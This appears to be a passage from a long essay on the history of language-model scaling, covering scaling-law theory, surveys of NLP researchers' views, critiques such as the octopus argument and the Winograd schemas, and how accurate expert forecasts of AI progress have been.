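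For a collection of simple children's stories, the team measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Both were consistent with the learning curves of transformers trained on those texts, without any adjustment to make them fit. By this account, ten times as many stories let a model use about 3.7 times as much preceding text.

The theory also suggests why counting models fell behind. Cagnetta and colleagues expect that it doesn't apply to n-gram models and shallow networks, because these learn too slowly to make good use of a longer context. They suspect that many deep architectures share the same exponent, as the two kinds of recurrent network at Baidu did. Their experiments so far cover contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while current models use far longer ones.

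Power-law scaling may not be specific to language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes models that learned to predict random walks, in which each step goes to a random neighbour in a network of points. Their losses followed power laws nearly as closely as those of language models, and sometimes more closely. A complete theory of scaling would have to explain these results too.

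### Scale or architecture?

A good deal of the progress came from new designs and faster hardware rather than from scale alone. A trigram model trained on all the text in the world would still have predicted each word from only the two before it. Jozefowicz and colleagues beat a much larger network with a better one, transformers overtook LSTMs of the same size, and Chinchilla beat Gopher without extra compute. In *A Better Lesson*, his 2019 reply to Sutton, the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks argued that AI still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved into designing networks and preparing data.

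But once researchers had a design that could use long contexts, most of the further improvement in the Baidu and OpenAI experiments came from making it larger and giving it more text. At Baidu, varying the number of layers changed the loss by 1.5 per cent, while ten times as much text lowered it by 14 per cent. At OpenAI, large changes in a transformer's shape changed the loss by only a few per cent, while going from a million to 1.5 billion parameters lowered it from about 4.0 to 2.3. A good design would also have been unimpressive without scale. By the 2020 formula, a transformer with a million parameters has a perplexity of about 55, and few people would have guessed from its output what a larger one could do.

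Better hardware made the larger models affordable, so it is not really a rival explanation. GPT-3 had 70,000 times as many parameters as the speech network that Ellis and Morgan spent three weeks training on special-purpose machines in 1999.

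## 2018 to 2025: how NLP researchers judged large models

Companies ran most of the large scaling experiments between 2017 and 2022, while many NLP researchers followed the work from universities. Their views are well documented because a group from three American universities surveyed the field in May and June 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The survey of 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked NLP researchers whether they agreed or disagreed, fully or weakly, with each of 32 statements. It also asked them to guess how many of their colleagues would agree, which is why the organisers called it a metasurvey.

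Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years. The published results cover only this group, about 5 per cent of the 6,323 people who qualified. With 327 answers, chance can shift a result by up to about five points, but differences between those who chose to answer and those who didn't are a larger source of uncertainty. The organisers recruited through mailing lists, a conference and social media, and 37 per cent of respondents had heard of the survey on Twitter. Americans made up 58 per cent of the sample but only 35 per cent of the field's professional association. They were also much more likely than Europeans to say that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense (61 per cent against 31). The sample may therefore make the field look more favourable to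 language models than it was, although the large share of academics (73 per cent) could have had the opposite effect.

Only 17 per cent of respondents agreed with the survey's sweeping statement about scaling, that given the data and computing power that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough "to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". On average, respondents guessed that 47 per cent would agree, and this gap between predicted and actual agreement was the widest in the survey.

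| Statement (shortened) | Agreed, % | Average guess, % |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques can solve any important NLP problem | 17 | 47 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72 | 58 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88 | 65 |
| NLP should draw more on other sciences | 82 | 53 |
| A text-only model could understand language | 51 | 49 |

Half the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar or word senses, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51 per cent thought the same of strong assumptions designed by experts. Rosenfeld had asked for both in 2000. Of the respondents, 61 per cent expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to take clear inspiration from the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. In the post *Survey of NLP Researchers*, one of the organisers called this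 very optimistic, since the same claim was "pretty clearly false" of the most-cited systems at the time.

Respondents could expect a lot from larger models without being among the 17 per cent who agreed with the statement about scaling. Someone who expected the models to master translation, summarising and question answering, but not languages with hardly any written text, had to disagree with it. In the same survey, 57 per cent agreed that recent large-scale modelling was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. Since 83 per cent rejected the statement about scaling, at least about 40 per cent must have rejected it while also seeing large-scale modelling as a significant step towards AGI.

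Later events also cannot settle who was right, because the statement covers the whole century and people can disagree about which techniques were "established" in 2022. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on human ratings of its answers, a method it had applied to GPT-3 only a few months before the survey. According to the organiser's post, people who tested early versions of the survey pushed the wording towards positions that seemed controversial.

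Respondents' expectations of scale are clearer from their answers about where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The largest group, 33 per cent, chose new ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. Respondents had expected more data and better hardware to be the most popular answer. They consistently overestimated how keen their colleagues were on scaling, so a sceptic in 2022 could easily have felt outnumbered despite being in a large majority.

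### Two surveys from 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed AI researchers for a report on the future of the field. About 76 per cent of those who answered thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. TechSpot attributed this figure to all 475 survey participants, but participants chose which subjects to answer questions about. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on AI that acts through a physical body. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76 per cent figure is based on between 150 and 260 people who chose that subject.

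Many researchers also still believed in built-in structure. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 per cent estimated that at least half the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, received complete answers from 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29 per cent called current systems based on language models intelligent, and 40 per cent expected to call future systems built on similar technology intelligent. Among students, 56 per cent called current systems intelligent, compared with only about 23 per cent of senior researchers. On a list of animals and machines, current language models got fewer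 ticks for intelligence than ants and more than amoebas.

About a third of respondents said that current systems lack understanding. Højer and colleagues took this as a change since 2022, when researchers were evenly split over whether a text-only model could understand language. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys used different questions, and leaving a box unticked is weak evidence of a belief. ChatGPT has no body, yet 47 per cent of the same respondents did not tick "embodiment" as something current systems lack.

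Neither survey measured how much improvement people expected from the next tenfold increase in data or compute. A researcher can refuse to call a model intelligent and still expect a larger one to do much more. Both surveys predate the mathematical results that OpenAI's chief scientist described in 2026, so they may not reflect current opinion.

### The octopus and the bear

Some critics argued that no amount of text would be enough for a model to learn meaning. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, defined a language model as a system trained only to predict text, and meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate. They concluded that, because the training text contains the language but not the intentions, a system trained this way has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

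They illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but then A writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defence. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't invent useful advice.

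Bender and Koller's argument about meaning does not depend on how well a model performs. They could accept that a model gives excellent advice about bears and still deny that it knows what a bear is. But they also made a prediction about performance. In an appendix, they had GPT-2 complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that any pure language model would. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, yet it added two-digit numbers almost without error.

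The prediction also assumed that a machine must grasp meaning, as they defined it, to add or give sensible advice. The octopus example makes this assumption look safer than it is, because the octopus has read only the messages of two people who may never have mentioned a bear. GPT-3's training text included a great many pages about animals, weapons and escapes, and a model can combine information from those pages without having encountered the things they describe. How far text can substitute for experience therefore depends partly on the amount and variety of the text, and a thought experiment can't show how much they matter.

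William Merrill and colleagues showed in 2021 that there may still be a limit in principle to what a model can learn from text. They studied artificial languages in which a text can include statements that two expressions are equal. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a program can use these statements to work out which expressions mean the same thing. If values change with context, as the value of "it" does in English, then for some languages no program can do this, however much text it reads. Like Baum and Haussler's proof about networks with too few examples, this proof concerns perfect solutions to the worst cases, and a model can be useful without being perfect.

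Bender and Koller allowed that a system could learn meaning from text combined with something else, such as pictures. Developers now train many models on images, and on feedback about whether a program runs or an answer is correct, so the argument does not cover these models. Julian Michael, first author of the metasurvey, wrote a paper-length reply, *To Dissect an Octopus*. Bender has not changed her mind, and called the shift towards chatbots "a dead end" in a 2025 Quanta Magazine collection of recollections from 19 current and former NLP researchers.

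### The Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto had proposed a more easily testable limit in 2011. He suggested testing machines with pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big", which changes what "it" refers to. Levesque named the pairs Winograd schemas after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972.

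In a 2012 paper with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, Levesque wanted the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a collection of text should reliably answer them. For example, counting how often "trophy" and "big" occur together doesn't help much, since both trophies and suitcases can be big. The three researchers thought that anything able to answer a series of such questions would very probably be thinking in the full human sense.

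The first competition, in 2016, offered 25,000 dollars to any program that reached 90 per cent accuracy. The best entry got 58 per cent. In 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google tried a simple method with neural language models. They replaced "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and chose the version that the models gave the higher probability.

| Year | System | Right answers, % |
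|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best competition entry (60 other questions) | 58 |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's combination of 14 language models | 63.7 |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7 |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on similar questions | 90.1 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without examples | 88.3 |

All the scores except the first are for the same 273 sentences. People recruited online had got about 92 per cent of them right, and eight years after Levesque's proposal, a model that had learned mainly from text scored nearly as high.

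Flaws in the test explain part of this. Some sentences contained an easy clue. If a tree falls on a roof and somebody has "it" repaired, the word "repaired" points to the roof, because people seldom repair trees. One analysis counted 37 such sentences among the 273. OpenAI also found 132 of the schemas in GPT-3's training text, in a different format, though leaving out the overlapping questions lowered the score by only 2.6 points. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues created a harder set of about 44,000 questions, called WinoGrande, and used a program to remove those with easy clues. Their best model got 79 per cent right in 2019, against 94 per cent for people. GPT-4 reached 87.5 per cent in 2023, so removing the clues only delayed the rise in scores.

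In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), written with Vid Kocijan, Gary Marcus and Thomas Lukasiewicz, Davis and Morgenstern accepted that programs had beaten the test, but not that those programs had acquired common sense. Davis and Morgenstern's 2012 forecast had been right about the statistical tests that seemed obvious at the time, such as counting phrases on the web, but they had wrongly assumed that other ways of learning from text would have the same limits.

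### Rules, reliability and the physical world

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had been making a different objection since the 1990s, that neural networks don't learn general rules. In an example from his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), a simple network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which end in 0. When the network is then given 1111, it answers 1110, though a person would copy the number correctly.

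During training, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the signal passing through it. For even numbers, the last input is always 0, so the weights attached to it never change, and the network learns to keep the last output at 0. Training on a million more even numbers would not change this, but a single pass over both even and odd numbers would. Large text collections contain far more kinds of example than the collections of 2001. Transformers also apply the same weights at every position in a text, so what they learn at one position can carry over to others.

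Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this ability on a larger scale in 2018. They trained recurrent networks to turn commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into sequences of actions, then gave them commands that required longer sequences than any in training. The best network got about 21 per cent right, and Marcus cited their work as support. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave the same test to an OpenAI model related to GPT-3. The model got 16 per cent right when the prompt contained ordinary worked solutions, but 99.7 per cent when it contained 14 examples showing how to break a command into parts.

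That dependence on the prompt fits Marcus's other complaint, that language models are unreliable. The computer scientist Yejin Choi told Quanta Magazine about a 2023 paper in which GPT models that seemed good at multiplication did very badly with three- or four-digit numbers. In 2025 AAAI still called making AI systems factual and trustworthy the largest topic in AI research, and wrote that most scientists were pessimistic about solving the problem soon.

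Unreliability is a weaker argument against scaling than it seems, because a model that fails most long tasks may need only a modest improvement to complete most of them. If a model makes independent mistakes in 1 per cent of steps and never notices them, it completes a 100-step calculation correctly 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If scaling cuts the error rate to 0.1 per cent, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

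Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, argued that text leaves out what everyone knows about the physical world. In a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he gave the example that an object on a table moves with the table when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. About a year later, OpenAI's chat models were correctly answering questions about such situations. Perhaps nobody had written the fact down as a general statement, but many stories and instructions make sense only if it is true.

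LeCun later put numbers to the argument. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data. A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, has received 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about fifty times less. The comparison is shaky, because most of what the eye sees repeats what it saw a moment before, and children born blind also acquire common sense. LeCun replies that a system needs such repetition to learn from raw observations.

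AAAI made a version of the same argument in 2025, in a chapter on AI with a physical body. The chapter held that text lacks the everyday knowledge people assume they share, and that a system can acquire this knowledge only by interacting with the world. The example of the object on the table suggests that a system can learn to describe the world without such interaction. Acting in the world is harder, and the same chapter reported that nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. LeCun also kept his view. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that scaling up language models alone would not lead to human-level AI, and he left Meta at the end of that year to work on systems that learn how the world behaves.

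### What researchers remember

Interviews suggest how such views spread, but hindsight can distort what people remember. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) between November 2022 and May 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Quanta conducted its interviews even later.

Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, told Quanta Magazine that his research team had dismissed transformers in the summer of 2017 as "a flash in the pan". Raymond Mooney of the University of Texas and Nazneen Rajani, then his student, discussed the transformer paper in a reading group. Mooney remembers finding it "sort of interesting", while Rajani remembers thinking it looked like a turning point.

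Publications from the time show that the field soon adopted the transformer design. In 2018, Google released BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. Gururaja and colleagues found that by 2021, 46.7 per cent of the papers in the main archive of NLP research cited it. The remaining doubts were about size. Samuel Bowman, one of the metasurvey's organisers, recalls a general assumption that transformers wouldn't get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. While checking entries to a popular leaderboard at New York University, he noticed that more and more of the gains came from using old or simple ideas on a larger scale.

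Christopher Potts of Stanford remembers testing GPT-3 to show his group that it had only memorised things. He expected it to fail his logic questions, but after several tries he reported that it was "definitely much more than a party trick". If his memory is accurate, using the model for an afternoon changed his mind after published loss curves had failed to.

### Why academic NLP saw little of scaling

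Like DARPA's early speech evaluations, NLP competitions with a fixed training set rewarded better methods and excluded systems trained on more text. One researcher told Gururaja and colleagues that everybody used to know Google's system was better, because Google trained on the entire internet, but that reviewers didn't require anyone to match it. Researchers could know that more data helped and still publish little about how much it helped.

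Some interviewees also blamed DARPA, which from 2001 wanted measurable progress every year. They thought this deprived ideas that did not produce quick results, including neural networks, of support. Others credited the same measurements with moving the field away from elegant methods that worked badly. After 2018, popular benchmarks let researchers pretrain a model on any text, and the leaderboards began to show the effect of scale, which earlier competitions had hidden.

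Many interviewees gave scaling low status because they thought it was easy and likely to succeed. One said that "once you have that GPU", it's "super simple". A minority disagreed, pointing to the engineering involved and to abilities that appeared unexpectedly in large models. The low status therefore doesn't prove that people expected scaling to fail, but it did mean that a young researcher had little to gain from measuring how much it could achieve, since reviewers reward new ideas.

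The computation required was another obstacle. Training GPT-3 is usually estimated to have taken about 3 × 10²³ operations. A single graphics processor performing 30 trillion operations a second would have needed more than 300 years. But universities could have measured learning curves with much smaller models. They could have trained many of the models behind OpenAI's 2020 formulas, and Banko and Brill had shown in 2001 how much a researcher could learn by changing only the amount of text.

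Academics were also suspicious of the companies' results. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that the people scaling models in industry had never been close to academic NLP and that the two groups seldom talked. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters and charged for access, so many academics disapproved of papers about it. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen dropped her plan for another benchmark because testing GPT-3 seemed to her like "product testing for free". The objection to unreproducible science was reasonable, but it also gave academics a reason to ignore the strongest evidence about scale.

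Hardware had shaped opinion for much longer. Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available computers rather than because it is the best. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, which the general-purpose processors of the 1980s and 1990s did poorly. Graphics processors, built for video games, do them well. In Hooker's example, a network learned to recognise cats in 2012 on 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another team did comparable work with two cores and four graphics processors.

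Researchers who found neural networks impractical in the 1990s therefore reached that conclusion partly because of the computers they had. The transformer may also have benefited from the hardware lottery. It processes all the tokens of a training text at once, which keeps a graphics processor busy, while a recurrent network has to read them in order. Gururaja and colleagues describe a similar "software lottery", in which people choose the methods that popular programming tools make easy. Few people have trained very large versions of the designs that lost, so nobody knows how well those would have scaled.

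## 1997 to 2026: how accurate expert forecasts of AI progress have been

In 1997 the speech researcher Roger Moore gave attendees at a speech recognition workshop twelve statements about the future and asked them to write down the year they expected each to come true, or "never". He repeated the survey every six years, so the results show how researchers changed their dates as the earlier ones passed. Less of the 2022 metasurvey can be checked, because most of its statements were opinions without a deadline.

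### Dates from speech researchers

According to Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, the organisers kept the first results private because they worried about the reaction of funding agencies. (ASRU is the name of the workshop.) Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, compare all five rounds. These are the median dates for six of the statements:

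| Statement (shortened) | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| People normally book flights by talking to a machine | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Machines transcribe as accurately as the average person | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
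| A machine can pass for human in a ten-minute phone call | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Most recognisers have abandoned n-gram models | not asked | 2100 | 2045 | 2030 | 2030 |

The attendees surveyed in 1997 expected nine of the twelve events to happen by 2020. In 2021, the median respondent still expected six of those nine to be at least four years away. The events should have come twelve years closer between 1997 and 2009, but the overall median forecast went from 13 years away to 19. Moore found strong evidence that people put most hard challenges "a fixed distance into the future". One respondent in 1997 answered every question with "in 10 years", and added that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25.

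The last two rows of the table moved the other way. In 2003, 47 per cent of respondents thought that most recognisers would never completely abandon n-gram models, and 41 per cent said the same of hidden Markov models. By 2021 nobody gave that answer for either. The predicted date for the phone call moved twenty years closer between 2009 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Speech researchers thus expected products too soon and overestimated how long their own methods would last.

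The earliest median forecast for transcription, made in 1997, was 2020, and it was probably the most accurate. Individual answers that year ranged from 1997 to 3001. OpenAI's Whisper came within a fraction of a percentage point of professional transcribers in 2022. The median had moved to 2030 in 2003, the year Moore published his discouraging estimate. The latest medians are less reliable than the earlier ones because only 21 people responded in 2021, compared with 127 in 2009.

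Some of these forecasts cannot be scored because nobody decided when a statement had come true. One statement, based on inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction for the 2000s, was that telephones would translate between speakers of different languages. Microsoft offered a preview of spoken translation on Skype in 2014, but the 2015 attendees gave a median date of 2035, presumably because they had better translation in mind.

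### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts that would be easier to score. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best result any AI system would reach on four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. The tests included MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and MMLU, the collection of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher.

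| Test | Predicted for June 2022, % right | Result, % right |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Recognising actions in video clips | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| Recognising photographs altered to fool the system | 70.4 | 66.6 |

Performance on the two language tests improved much faster than predicted and video recognition slightly faster, while resistance to altered photographs improved more slowly than predicted. The forecasters had not expected MATH to pass 50 per cent until 2025. The size of the error on MATH was partly luck, because the record stood at about 7 per cent until Google published its result on the last day that counted. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too optimistic.

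The forecasters also gave ranges, and the results on MATH and MMLU fell outside their 90 per cent intervals. To judge whether two misses out of four is a bad record, one needs the idea of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster's 90 per cent intervals miss one time in ten. If the four results were independent, such a forecaster would miss at least two of them with a probability of

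6 × 0.1² × 0.9² + 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.05

The three terms are the probabilities of two, three and four misses. About one good forecaster in twenty would do this badly by chance. But the results were not independent, because a better language model can raise the scores on both MATH and MMLU. If those two intervals always missed together, the probability of at least two misses would be about 11 per cent. Two misses are therefore weak evidence of bad calibration. The size of the miss on MATH is stronger evidence. Hypermind's software limited the width of some intervals, but a group with a good forecasting record, working without that limit, gave such a score only about a one in four chance even by 2026.

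Some forecasts were more accurate the next year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared the results of June 2023 with forecasts he had published a year earlier. The MATH record, by then 69.6 per cent, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU record at the 66th, so both were well within the range he expected. Forecasters on the public platform Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters did worse, and the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

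Steinhardt had thought that AI experts underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did. He now suspected that this was true of experts' casual remarks but not of their careful forecasts. When he checked his own reasoning, he found that he had expected gains from larger models but had forgotten that developers would also train them on more data.

### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran a larger contest from June to October 2022. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in one of these fields. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions, as they explain in the Forecasting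 Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters, % | Experts, % |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

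If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of the probabilities in each column, about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. If all four depended entirely on how good language models became, the chance could be as high as the smallest probability in the column, 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The chance implied by each group's forecasts lies between these extremes, so the superforecasters were clearly too pessimistic, while the experts could have been reasonable but unlucky.

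The superforecasters' intervals were also too narrow in the first round. They gave only a 5 per cent chance that the MATH record would exceed 55 per cent in 2024, and it passed that score a year early. Steinhardt's explanation was that they had missed Google's result of 50 per cent, which came out around the time they made their forecasts.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more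 accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Neither group's members individually beat a formula that continued existing trends. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions suited such a formula because they concerned rare events or slow changes. The formula works less well when a trend changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that three of four measures of AI ability rose faster after the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models' scores also improved two to three times as fast as those of other models.

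### When researchers expect human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI are the best known and the hardest to score. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey begun in 2012, in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2022 and even odds by 2040. Among the most-cited AI researchers, the medians were 2024 for a 10 per cent chance, 2050 for even odds and 2070 for 90 per cent. Later surveys used different definitions and groups, so their dates are only loosely comparable.

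AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers three times, using nearly the same questions, about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date for even odds was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that it fell to 2047 in the autumn of 2023, while the date for a 10 per cent chance moved from 2029 to 2027. The even-odds date had therefore moved by one year in six years, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

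Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less than the general forecast for human-level AI. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers gave earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11 in the second survey, with an average change of one year. Changes in the general forecast may reflect researchers' mood more than a revised view of what machines can do.

Some of the task forecasts can already be checked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the 2016 respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. They predicted that AI would write good high-school essays in 2026, but ChatGPT was doing so by the end of 2022. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but in 2023 Grace and colleagues were still asking when that would happen. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that researchers surveyed in 2019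 expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had.

Forecasts for mathematics also differed from one survey to the next. In 2023 researchers gave even odds that AI could solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in *Wave 2* (2025) of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered questions about AI in science between August and September 2025. According to Bazir's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, the experts gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030, and a 60 per cent chance by 2040. The two forecasts are only roughly comparable, because LEAP's question also counted substantial help from AI.

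Some individual predictions were too early. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecaster who gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, which the same collection rates as mostly false.

In the spring of 2026, the LEAP experts gave artificial general intelligence an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median date, if it arrives, as 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The institute's definition excludes mainly physical work, so one might have expected an earlier date than in the AI Impacts survey of 2023. According to *A visualization of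 changing AGI timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers known for expecting human-level AI soon, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the following year. The 421 people who answered were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

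| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing faults in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
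| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's five benchmark forecasts were good. Two were somewhat low, one was somewhat high, one was almost exact, and the fifth, for open-ended machine-learning problems, was nearly right. Forecasting became easier while the survey was open, because OpenAI announced that its o3 model had reached 24 per cent on FrontierMath and 72 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted higher scores than the others but were no more accurate.

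The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the organisers had supplied an outdated starting figure. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the outcome.

The LEAP panel forecast 2026 progress on a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR records how long human experts take to complete a set of software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The best model scored 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The gain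 in those 18 days was more than four fifths of what the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checks their own predictions partway through the year. The lower target for mathematics, solving the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, was met in July when several AI systems got perfect scores. A higher target for creative work, writing an original text adventure with ten hours of excellent play from a one-paragraph request, was still unmet.

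### Predictions that came too early

The most famous forecasts in AI were too optimistic. In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov forty years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both men had seen programs prove theorems and play board games, and they assumed, without learning curves to extrapolate, that the rest of intelligence would be no harder.

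Forecasters of self-driving cars had working machines to judge from. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to ride in them within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, in part of one metropolitan area. By the spring of 2025 it was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities. Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but this did not happen. A car that handles 99 per cent of situations makes an impressive demonstration but still needs a driver, and developers spent most of their time on the remaining situations.

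Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Programs read many kinds of scan well, but radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and hospitals need evidence, approval and someone to take responsibility before a program can work alone.

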